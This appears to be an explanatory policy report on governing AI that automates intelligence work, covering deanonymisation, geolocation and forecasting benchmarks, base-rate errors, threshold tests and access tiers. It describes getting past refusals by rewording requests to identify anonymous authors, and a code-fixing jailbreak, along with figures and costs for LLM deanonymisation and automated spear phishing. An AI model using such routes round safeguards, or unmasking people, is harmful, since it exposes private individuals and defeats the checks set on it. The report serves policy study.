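# Access controls, audits and reporting duties for AI that automates intelligence work

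## What automated intelligence is and why rules for it are hard to time

Automated intelligence is the use of AI systems to do the work of intelligence analysts, who collect and combine information about people, organisations and states and draw conclusions for decision-makers. "Intelligence" here has its espionage sense. Many of these systems are general-purpose AI models of the kind companies sell for writing, research and programming. Intelligence agencies already use them, defence companies market tools based on them, and much of the information they analyse is publicly available.

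Rules for AI that automates intelligence work are hard to write well. Few people outside the agencies know how good the systems are, so early rules rely on guesswork, but waiting may leave little to restrain.

### What analysts do

*AI and expertise*, an article by Martin in the CIA's journal, describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and military planners cannot walk round an enemy's missile sites. So they delegate the observing, and some of the interpreting, to a service that recruits sources, takes satellite photographs and intercepts messages.

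Intelligence work has four stages. Collection gathers the raw material. Processing makes it usable, for example by translating an intercepted call, labeling the objects in a photograph or entering a shipping record in a database. In analysis, someone works out what the material means, how far to trust it and what may happen next. Delivery gives the result to the decision-maker as a report or briefing, and the decision-maker's questions start another round of collection.

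A generation ago, collecting information was the hard part of intelligence work, and services risked lives for a single document. *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says this has reversed: "Information is cheap. Processing it is expensive, and sense-making is exquisite." CSIS's earlier brief, *The Analytic Edge*, describes the American analyst of 2020 as having several queues of incoming reports, hand-kept spreadsheets and no way to bring them together, and writing "intelligence" updates that only summarise the news. The director of the US agency that analyses satellite pictures once said that, if trends held, intelligence organisations could soon need more than 8 million imagery analysts. Deloitte's *Artificial intelligence impact on future intelligence analysis* puts that at over five times the number of people with top secret clearances in the whole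 US government.

So analysts' time has been the scarce resource, and a service able to intercept a whole population's messages could still read only a few of them. Staffing budgets, rather than laws, imposed that limit, and AI models can remove it.

### What changes when models do the analysis

In *The Case for Using Robots in Intelligence Analysis*, Yeh (2015) was already asking how automation might affect the demand for analysts, and described a US research programme to analyse public data continuously and automatically to anticipate riots, epidemics and political crises. Software at the time did separate parts of the job, such as scraping web pages, filtering by keyword or picking out names. Newer models can combine these tasks. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes how they write search queries, extract people and places from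 the results, synthesise material from different kinds of sources and draft a preliminary report. Open-source intelligence is intelligence drawn from information that anyone can lawfully obtain.

In *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025) imagine automated intelligence at the scale of a state, in a country with "CIA analysts in a data-center". They think models that handle images as well as text are on track to do strategic analysis that people used to do. Such models would combine satellite imagery, phone-location traces, social media records and written documents in a single system, where a user could ask questions and search and analyse the records together. Joining records from different sources in this way is called data fusion.

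The paper includes a preliminary uplift study, an experiment on how much better people do a task with AI than without it. It also proposes a taxonomy of the "ground truth" questions that these systems will answer. The term presumably means questions with factual answers, such as how many aircraft are at a base, rather than matters of judgment, such as whether to worry about them.

The paper also gives a high-level model of what determines how capable a state's system is, tying national competitiveness to the capability and cost of the country's frontier models (its most advanced AI models). *Design sketches* (2026), a set of proposals from Forethought, a research organisation that would like to see automated open-source intelligence widely used, adds that people with privileged access to private information will keep a big advantage and that the tools may need large computing budgets. A state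 with a slightly worse model and a much better archive might well have the more capable system, which is a reason not to regulate models alone.

Kruus and colleagues address their recommendations to nation-states that want to remain strategically competitive. For such states, governing the technology partly means keeping up with rivals, which can conflict with any rule that slows their own agencies down. Little other work exists on the subject. *First paper on governing automated OSINT and scoping an institutional home*, a Manifund funding request by one of the paper's authors, calls the field "nearly empty" and describes the paper as, to the applicant's knowledge, the first academic work on governing the technology.

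US intelligence agencies already automate some of their work. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It* reports that the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the United States, automates speaker identification and translation across more than 90 languages, and that the CIA has a platform called OSIRIS that summarises open sources and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot. The article adds that an analyst may get machine-generated correlations in seconds but then wait hours or days for other people to validate the sourcing and approve the product.

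When AI produces intelligence faster than people can review it, the output either waits for a person or goes out with less checking. Some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. In a 38-day air campaign against Iran, AI synthesised targeting data in support of strikes on roughly 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. It is hard to picture the old kind of review at that rate.

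### One company, four kinds of record

An invented case shows what fusion adds. Tarn Optics makes camera lenses at a single factory and advertises nothing else.

Each of the following details about a factory reveals little by itself. Satellite pictures show that cars have begun to fill its car park at night, perhaps because business is good or the building needs repairs. Phone-location records without names show a few devices travelling between the factory and a military test range. On social media, one engineer complains about a cancelled holiday and another posts pictures from a colleague's leaving party. A public planning register lists an application for a secure workshop on the site, but few people will ever read it.

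Together, the four suggest that Tarn has taken on military work, which is running late and depends on a handful of engineers, one of whom has just left. The system may also be able to identify the phones' owners. Linking an anonymous record to a real person is called deanonymisation. It turns a finding about a company into one about where particular people live and how they feel about their employer, even though nobody at Tarn disclosed any of this.

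The military explanation may also be wrong. Suppose the test range lets a cycling club use its roads at weekends, the cars belong to roofing contractors, and the workshop is for a customer who makes banknote scanners. Every record would still be accurate. Each new source made the military explanation seem better supported, but none tested it, and a fluent summary would read the same whether the explanation was right or wrong.

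People can do this kind of work without AI. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020, Bellingcat, an independent open-source investigations group, identified the agents responsible from leaked telephone metadata, flight records and Navalny's own memory of his travels. One agent had switched on his phone near Navalny's hotel that night, as CSIS recounts. AI makes it practical to do such work more often. An investigator picks one case that deserves the effort, whereas an automated system could run the Tarn exercise on every firm in the industry, including those nobody had reason to suspect.

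### Who uses it, and what can go wrong

States have the most information to work with, because they can combine public sources with intercepts and informants. CSIS reports that China's Ministry of State Security has developed an AI system that can track American spies. Companies both use and supply the technology. Dozens of defence technology firms are testing analytic tools in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, hoping to sell them to other governments, according to The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*. Journalists and investigators use the same methods to expose states. Criminals need the least from the technology. A blackmailer targets one person at a time, needs no strategic judgement, and loses little if the analysis is wrong about the first ten targets.

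These users pose different threats. Mass surveillance is mainly a danger from states, because it requires data on nearly everybody. It was well advanced before the current models. In 2018 a senior CIA technology officer said that in many places the local security service no longer needed to follow the agency's officers to know where they were. Any of these users can target individuals, and the harm to a dissident or a former spouse is much the same whether or not the searcher works for a government. Strategic surprise occurs between states, when one learns what another believed it had hidden or gains a lead in analysis that its rivals do not know about until it acts.

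Any user can be confidently wrong, and opinions differ on whether AI makes this problem better or worse. Israel had a copy of Hamas's attack plan at least a year before 7 October 2023, and an analyst had pointed out that a Hamas exercise matched it. CSIS attributes the failure to cognitive bias in interpreting the intelligence, not to a lack of collection. In an earlier brief, CSIS had hoped that AI would help by surfacing the contrary reports that analysts discount. AI could do so if analysts ask for those reports, but if they use it to build the case for what they already think, it will do that too, faster and in better prose. A model that invents evidence adds another danger, and CSIS gives the example of a system that hallucinates preparations for a coup.

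Blunt restrictions are risky because the tools have such a mix of users. If ministries could get a licence and small newsrooms could not, people who expose abuses would lose the tools while some of those who commit abuses kept them. Forethought thinks the benefits are most likely if many people have the tools, because information advantages are then harder to exploit. It calls this a judgement call and concedes that the tools could empower unsavoury actors as much as society at large, or more. The argument for wide access is strongest for analysis of governments and large companies, and much weaker for analysis of private individuals, who gain nothing when everyone can look them up.

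### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, when a society can still control a technology, it does not know enough about the harmful consequences to justify doing so, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

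*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a young technology is still changing, and its effects show only once people have built it into products, deployed it widely and arranged their affairs around it. Those same steps also make the technology harder to change.

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power, and casts doubt on whether they still hold. Automated intelligence gives some reason to share that doubt, mostly in ways that make regulation harder.

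The dilemma assumes an early period in which control is easy. For automated intelligence, much of that period may have passed unnoticed, because nobody had to invent a technology specifically for spying. Searching, extracting, summarising and drafting are ordinary office skills, and developers improve them for ordinary customers. A model that gets better at reviewing contracts probably gets better at reading a target's correspondence, and no launch event marks the point when these skills together become good enough for an intelligence service.

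There is also little to detect from outside. When the Soviet Union secretly tested a nuclear device in Kazakhstan, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters within days and weeks. Some senior officials in Washington still did not want to believe the result. A comparable means of detection for AI is unlikely, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*.

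Automated intelligence departs most sharply from Collingridge's second assumption, which concerns knowledge. He expected the consequences to become apparent eventually, through use. But the heaviest users of automated intelligence work in secret, and their targets seldom learn what led to a refused visa or a raid. In an April 2026 speech, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) called the speech a "rare public glimpse". If the public gets only glimpses, control can become costly and slow without the consequences ever becoming apparent.

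The dilemma also assumes that somebody has both the authority and the will to control the technology. In this case the regulator is also a leading customer, and it wants to adopt the technology quickly. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech." Ratcliffe has a point, because a service that waits for certainty may lose ground to one that does not. But every rival service can reason the same way, and nothing in that reasoning determines when to stop.

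Collingridge thought control was still possible. Genus and Stirling list the remedies in his book, which include keeping options open, making technology less sensitive to error, managing entrenchment (the way a technology becomes hard to remove once other things depend on it) and preferring decisions that people can correct when they turn out badly. For automated intelligence, these remedies favour rules that a government can tighten or drop as it learns, and they count against letting an agency come to depend on a system that nobody outside the agency has examined.

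Governments can use three kinds of measure. Access controls determine who may use a model or a body of data, and for what purposes. In an audit, someone independent checks what a developer or user of the system is doing. Reporting duties require those who build or run the systems to tell an authority when something has gone wrong. Access controls give a government time until the people they exclude can get the same capability elsewhere. During that time, the government can use audits and reports to find out whether the controls restrict the right people and uses.

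## Measuring what the systems can already do

Access controls usually apply to systems above a certain level of capability, and a regulator cannot set that threshold sensibly without knowing what current systems can do. Researchers have measured a few parts of intelligence work well, mostly those that a university can test with public data: identifying the people behind anonymous accounts, working out where someone took a photograph, and forecasting events. Hardly any measurements exist for data fusion, where the largest gains may lie.

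### Putting names to anonymous accounts

The most detailed measurements are of deanonymisation. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, can link a pseudonymous online account to its owner or to the owner's other accounts. Earlier methods needed data already organised in tables, such as the film ratings that Narayanan and Shmatikov used in 2008 to match anonymous Netflix users with public profiles on IMDb, a film website. Matching people by years of forum posts required a person to read the posts.

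Such a test requires known answers, which researchers lack for people who have stayed anonymous. Lermen's team got round this in two ways. They took people who had publicly linked two of their own accounts, removed the names, links and handles, and checked whether the system could match the accounts again. They also split individual posting histories in two and had the system look for the matching halves.

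In the simplest experiment, an AI agent with web search tried to name 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, from a description of each. It got 226 right (67%) and 25 wrong, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. In two small groups of Reddit users, the agent named 13 of 25 academics but only 9 of 36 people discussing software careers, probably because the software group's posts contained fewer distinctive details.

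In one experiment, the agent tried to identify scientists from interviews about their use of AI. Anthropic, an AI company, had published the interviews with 125 scientists, partly redacted to protect their identities. The agent proposed 11 names from the 33 interviews that discussed past research. The researchers judged 9 of them to be right, though they could not be certain without an answer key.

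The larger tests used fixed pools of candidates, which allowed errors to be measured properly. Precision is the share of a system's matches that are right, and recall is the share of all true matches that it finds. A system can raise its precision by answering only when its confidence is high, but this lowers its recall. The older method in the table is an adaptation of the Netflix attack.

| Test | People to match | Candidate pool | Older method, recall at 99% precision | LLM system, recall at 90% precision | LLM system, recall at 99% precision |
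|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Reddit users across film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Reddit users before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The film forums gave poor results because the system saw only people's opinions of films, and for nearly half the users the two sets of posts had just one film in common. Recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for users with one shared film and 48.1% for those with ten or more. In the LinkedIn test, letting the model reason for longer raised recall from 36.0% to 45.1% at 99% precision but made no real difference at 90%.

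Matching gets harder as the pool of candidates grows, but only gradually. At 90% precision, the LinkedIn system found 90% of true matches among 10 candidates, 68.3% among 1,000 and 55.2% among 89,000. Recall falls by about nine percentage points each time the pool grows tenfold. Extending that trend gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, but the measurements stop at 89,000, and a line through six points is weak evidence about a pool a thousand times larger. The figures also vary between runs. At 99% precision, recall on the full pool was 33.0% in the pool-size experiment and 45.1% in the main test, so a regulator using a 40% threshold would have reached a different conclusion from each.

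The real figures may be lower. People who link their accounts in public may never have cared much about anonymity, and two halves of one posting history are more alike than two accounts that somebody keeps apart on purpose. The models may also have seen some of the Reddit and Hacker News posts in training. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may therefore be too high, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real use, because a well-calibrated system should not guess wrongly more often about people outside the experiments. That seems plausible for ordinary users, but it is less clear for people who plant false details about themselves, and the experiments did not include them.

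The models have made investigations cheaper, though the researchers do not think they find anything that a skilled investigator would miss. At $1 to $4 an attempt, running the web-search agent on a million accounts would cost $1 million to $4 million. A state could easily afford that. Most blackmailers could not, but they could afford to look up ten people.

### Writing style, and people with known names

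Writing style alone is a weaker clue. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether an AI system could identify who wrote a news article by stylometry, the measurement of habits such as sentence length, punctuation and word choice. When the system had one named suspect and 500 of that person's earlier articles, it scored 0.827 on a scale that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.5. With ten suspects, the score fell to 0.363. With no suspects named, the system's first guess was right for 7.8% of articles, and the true author was among its top three guesses for 15.6%.

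Even the open search relied on a prepared library of journalists' work, and without it the system never named the right author. The test covered only English-language news. It used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so newer models may well score higher.

Starting from a name is much easier. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), which Lermen's team cite as a forerunner, tested an AI system that searched public sources for information about 101 participants. The information was accurate and comprehensive in 88% of cases. The researchers then sent phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a link. Fully automated emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same share as emails written by human experts. In a control group, 12% clicked. The click rate is stronger evidence than the accuracy figure because it shows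 that the profiles were good enough to use.

### Photographs and forecasts

A photograph can reveal where someone lives even after they remove its location data. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world, leaving out famous landmarks and anything that named the place. Gemini-3-Flash, an inexpensive Google model, placed 25.71% of them within one kilometre of the right spot and 58.48% within 25 kilometres, for about $0.17 a photograph. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini placed 16.95% and 48.38% within those distances. The precise answers depended mostly on small local details. When the researchers altered a few of these in each picture, the share that Gemini placed within one kilometre fell to 3.81%.

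Other published scores for this task are less reliable than they look. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined five standard collections of test photographs. In four of them, 56% to 98% of the test pictures came from photographers whose other pictures were in the data that specialised systems train on or search. Those systems could score well by recognising a photographer's camera and habits, then copying the location of a similar shot. When the researchers ensured that no photographer appeared in both sets, one leading system's accuracy at naming the country fell from about 73% to 47%. Removing the same number of pictures at random barely changed such scores.

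Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol, two general-purpose models that use no reference data, also rose to first and second place on both collections that the researchers rebuilt. A regulator relying on the old rankings would have worried about specialist tools and overlooked products that anyone can subscribe to.

Forecasting is closer to what policymakers want from an intelligence service, and here AI systems have caught up quickly. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy concluded in April 2025 that no system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. Coups and invasions are too rare to supply much training data, and they can depend on one person's impulse. ForecastBench, a public contest, tests forecasting in general by comparing AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. By July 2026, several systems were statistically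 indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update their views. It also pointed out that one model's forecasts had correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown, which suggests that the model copied them. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are fair, and the institute acknowledges that the human baseline is old.

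Good Judgment also cited another platform, Metaculus, where professionals had been comfortably beating the bots. In mid-2025, a team of bots trailed the professionals by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 the ten best bots trailed ten professionals by only 0.26 points, far too small a gap to be statistically significant. Since Metaculus uses fresh human forecasts, the complaint about an old baseline does not apply there.

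AI systems are probably about as good as expert forecasters on public questions that resolve soon. That is far from showing that they can provide strategic warning. No prediction market covers whether a particular general is about to defect, so a system that relies on other people's forecasts would lack them on the questions an agency most wants answered.

### What the tests leave out

None of these experiments tested data fusion of the kind in the Tarn Optics example, but the preliminary uplift study by Kruus and colleagues does address it. A fuller study would give two groups of analysts the same archive, let only one group use the AI system, and ask both groups questions whose answers the researchers already knew. It would have to record confident wrong answers as well as right ones.

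Work on open-source intelligence has similar gaps. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a July 2026 survey of 74 studies, found no standard open benchmark (a shared set of test tasks) for comparing systems. More than twenty of the studies mention hallucination, the invention of false content, as a concern, but only one measured how often it happened in a complete open-source intelligence system. The rate was 4%, under favourable conditions that other researchers cannot reproduce.

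The survey also found that researchers had tested AI agents only in conditions where no one was trying to mislead them. Intelligence services face opponents who plant false documents and stage activity for satellites. A system that does well in those tests might do very badly against such deception, and there is currently no figure for how badly.

Even where benchmarks exist, they can measure the wrong thing. On a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 91.25%, while human experts averaged 72.24%. Another test in the survey had models do the work of security analysts, who sort through a stream of reports, research the important ones and write up the findings. No model did the harder parts, such as describing who was behind an attack, to a standard that analysts would accept. The models in both tests are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems,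 but the gap between the two kinds of test is still relevant.

The agencies presumably have their own results. The CIA's roughly 300 AI projects included translation, data processing and tools for officers in the field, according to *CIA Moves to Embed AI Across Intelligence Workflows*. The number of projects doesn't show a regulator how often the tools were wrong.

### Why a good score can still produce mostly false alarms

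Suppose an agency runs a system over 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are real targets. The system catches 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It flags 90 targets and 9,999 other people, and misses ten targets. Fewer than 1% of the 10,089 people flagged are real targets.

The cause is the base rate, the share of real targets in the group the agency searches. When targets are very rare, false flags far outnumber correct ones even if the error rate among innocent people is small. For nine in ten flagged people to be real targets, a system that catches 90 targets could wrongly flag only ten people, or about one in 100,000 of the innocent people searched.

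Suppose instead that the same system checks twenty officials who had access to a leaked document, one of whom leaked it. It will flag the leaker nine times out of ten, and only about one such inquiry in six will also flag an innocent colleague. Over many inquiries, roughly 83% of the people flagged would be leakers. The true figure might be lower, because colleagues write alike and know the same things, so the system may confuse them more often than it would confuse strangers. Access to the document is also separate evidence against everyone on the list, whereas in the search of a million people, the flag may be the only evidence.

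Searching a population can still be useful in some cases. The people flagged are about 90 times as likely to be targets as people picked at random. If an analyst needs an hour to check each one, five or six analysts could check them all in a year, and an agency with that many to spare might think it worthwhile. But an agency that refused visas or ordered raids based on the flag alone would wrong about 111 people for every target it caught. Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021) similarly concluded in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* that the value of software that selects what analysts should read depends on its error rates, how the agency uses it, and the resources the agency devotes to the rest of the mission.

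Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the same effect in deanonymisation:

Precision = πR ÷ (πR + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts under investigation that have a true match in the candidate pool, and R is recall. M is the share of those matchable accounts that the system links to the wrong person, and F is the share of unmatchable accounts that it links to anyone. In the main tests every account had a match, so π was 1 and F did not matter. With the numbers from the population search (π = 0.0001, R = 0.9, F = 0.01, and M set to zero), precision is 0.9%, as before.

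Lermen's team also report that their system would still reach at least 9% recall at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That would make searches of whole populations practical, but the evidence for it is weak. To reach 90% precision at that base rate, the system could falsely match only about one in a million of the accounts that have no true match, and the experiment included only about 5,000 such accounts. A single false match among them would have cut the estimated precision to about 4%. The experiment found none, but that is compatible with a true error rate hundreds of times higher than one in a million. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates vary widely when matches are this rare.

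### Designing a threshold test

The designer of a threshold test has to decide on the task, the human comparison, the data supplied, the cost per answer, the acceptable error rate and who may see the results. Any of these choices can make the test's result misleading.

The test task should resemble the use that worries the regulator. Quiz questions are easy to mark but can make a model look like an expert analyst when it isn't one. Realistic exercises avoid that problem but cost more, so a test will include fewer of them, and an unlucky choice of scenario can decide the result. Ish and colleagues advise choosing the measure before anyone builds the system, which at least stops a developer from picking the one that makes the finished product look best.

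A test should also measure what a model can do even if it refuses, because a regulator who counts a refusal as a lack of ability could mistake a dangerous model for a safe one. Zhang and Zhang found that models typically refused a blunt request to identify an anonymous author but often complied with a milder one. Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can reliably block deanonymisation, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

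The choice of human comparison can reverse the conclusion about a system's ability. On Metaculus in summer 2026, the best bots as a team roughly tied with the professionals as a team, but four of the ten professionals individually beat every individual bot. A developer and a critic would quote different results. For some harms, experts are the wrong comparison. A stalker is seldom a trained investigator, so the useful measure is how much better an untrained person does with the system than without it. A state that already employs experts gains mainly in volume.

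Test data can make a system look more or less capable than it is. A test is too easy if the answers have leaked into the material, as with the photographers. This also happens in forecasting when researchers test models on questions that have already been resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes this problem in several studies that claim parity with superforecasters. A test on public data may also be too hard, because it leaves out data a real user would have. In the stylometry study, the true author was among the system's 20 candidates in 1.2% of cases without the prepared library and in 78.1% with it. An intelligence agency has a far better library than any university, while an outsider may have a worse one if platforms limit bulk access to posts. A careful regulator would test the same model with both poor and rich data and report the two scores separately.

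Developers can quote cost per answer in several ways. The Hacker News agent cost $1 to $4 per attempt, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. Neither figure includes the time a person would need to find out which names were wrong. A cap on spending can also hide a capability, since longer reasoning improved the most precise results in the LinkedIn test. Prices change quickly, so a threshold in dollars needs frequent revision.

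For the error rate, the regulator has to specify the precision, the size of the pool and the share of cases with no correct match. If every case has a match, the test cannot show how the system treats people who should not be on any list. A tester would also need about 300,000 innocent cases without a single error to be 95% confident that the system wrongly flags fewer than one innocent person in 100,000. Few published tests are nearly that large, so for population searches the regulator may also have to check error rates in actual use, for instance by sampling logs.

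Repeated testing can also produce misleading results. ForecastBench evaluates several systems every two weeks, and a forecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* warned that, with enough evaluations, one would eventually cross the line by chance. A developer who wants a model to stay under a threshold can also take advantage of chance by testing repeatedly and reporting the lowest score. Fixing the number of attempts in advance would deal with both problems.

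Publishing the whole test lets developers train on it and shows would-be abusers which tool works best. The United States has chosen to keep its cyber benchmark secret, but secrecy can hide flaws in a test. Jiang's team discovered the photographer problem because the test pictures and the names of the accounts that uploaded them were public. In a classified test, the same flaw could go unnoticed for years while officials relied on the rankings. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, the scores and a few sample tasks, keep the remaining tasks secret, and let outside reviewers inspect them in confidence. Lermen's team similarly published its results but withheld its matching code and processed datasets.

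A complete threshold might cover any system that can identify at least 30% of account owners at 99% precision, for no more than $5 an account, from a pool of 100,000 when half the accounts have no match. Judging by the published results, a system built from ordinary commercial models in early 2026 would probably come close. A regulator who adopted this threshold would soon be restricting products already on sale, but setting it higher would mean accepting that anyone with a modest budget can do whatever falls below it.

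## Access tiers for AI models

A regulator can use a threshold test to identify the systems that need restricting. The usual way to restrict them is to sort users into access tiers, which set who may use which capabilities and under what checks. AI companies have done this with their own customers for years. The US government began to do it too in 2026, mainly because it was worried about hacking.

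### Structured access

The idea comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). AI researchers at the time were mostly debating which of their models and findings to publish. Shevlane thought that choice was too crude for software with both good and bad uses, because anyone with enough information to run the system can use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they published it without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. People either couldn't use it at all or found substitute code online and had the full system.

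A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can set rules, watch for violations, cut off a customer or withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful, because customers send requests and get answers but never hold a copy. Shevlane calls the rules about who may do what "use controls". To protect them, the developer also needs controls that stop customers from retraining the model or training an imitation on its answers. Both kinds of control are very hard to enforce on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run unsupervised.

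One of Shevlane's early examples is close to intelligence work. Google sold an image-recognition service whose face recognition worked only on a particular set of celebrities, and Google limited which customers could use this feature.

### Choices in designing a tier

The bluntest option is to restrict a whole model, which blocks a customer who wants contracts reviewed as well as one who wants to find a dissident. A provider can instead restrict a tool, such as an agent that searches the web for a named person, or a data connection, which links the model to a body of records. Data can matter more than the model. In Zhang and Zhang's study of writing style, for example, the prepared library mattered more. But a provider cannot easily stop customers from uploading records they already hold.

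An access tier can also limit how many lookups each account makes. Suppose each account may look up 50 people a day. Looking up a million people would then take one account about 55 years, or 20,000 accounts a single day. Quotas therefore hinder mass surveillance, but they do almost nothing to protect an individual target, because a stalker needs only one lookup.

Next, the designer has to decide who qualifies for access. OpenAI sorted the uses of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, into those it considered generally safe (such as extracting keywords), those it banned (such as spam) and those it judged case by case (such as writing social media posts). Sorting by use is fairer to unusual applicants, such as a freelance reporter with no employer to vouch for them. However, the provider has to trust what applicants say they will do, so most schemes also look at who the applicant is.

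Providers can check a user's identity more easily than their purpose, at least for organisations. A provider can confirm that a law firm exists and that a person works there, but this won't reveal whether that person is looking up a former spouse. To check purpose, the provider has to compare what the user declared with what the user later does. If a newsroom registers an investigation into a mining company and then looks up 40 schoolteachers, someone should ask the newsroom why.

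That comparison requires logs. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. A month may be enough for hacking, where damage often shows quickly. People under surveillance may find out years later or never, so for intelligence uses, records of who looked up whom need to be kept longer. These records are sensitive. A newspaper's queries, for example, would show which officials it was investigating and perhaps who its source was. The provider should therefore keep the records sealed unless a complaint or a court order justifies opening them.

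An applicant who is refused access needs written reasons and an appeal to someone who had no part in the refusal. The appeal has to be quick, because a model may be the best available for only a few months.

Every tier needs a rule for when it opens to more people. A fixed date is predictable but may arrive before the safeguards are ready. A condition avoids that problem, but the restriction can last indefinitely if it benefits whoever judges the condition. Anthropic has chosen a condition. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Customers have to trust Anthropic to judge when that has happened.

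### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the US government a role in these choices. Officials had 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process for "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines this in consultation with the National Cyber Director and other officials.

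The same officials had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the definition, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to select "trusted partners", organisations that may use the model early. Those 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. Tom's Hardware reported that the window was 90 days in a draft that Trump declined to sign in May.

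Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. This limits only the order, because section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies have under existing law. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no enforceable rights, so a company that objects to its designation, or fails to become a trusted partner, would need another law to sue under.

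Designation isn't voluntary, because the NSA can assess a model whether or not the developer takes part. Officials share the results only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objects that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark (Breaking Defense, 2026). Developers can decline to hand over the model, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that refusing may put them at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

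Taking part could also achieve little. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says gaps could remain if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a different power, export control. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive, as a US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It required the company to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier as a general-use version of its more restricted Mythos models, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

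Anthropic shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, although the restriction covered only some users, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need controls on users' nationality.

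The letter gave no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it understood the problem to be a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. The company had an interest in playing down the finding, and outsiders couldn't check its account against the government's evidence.

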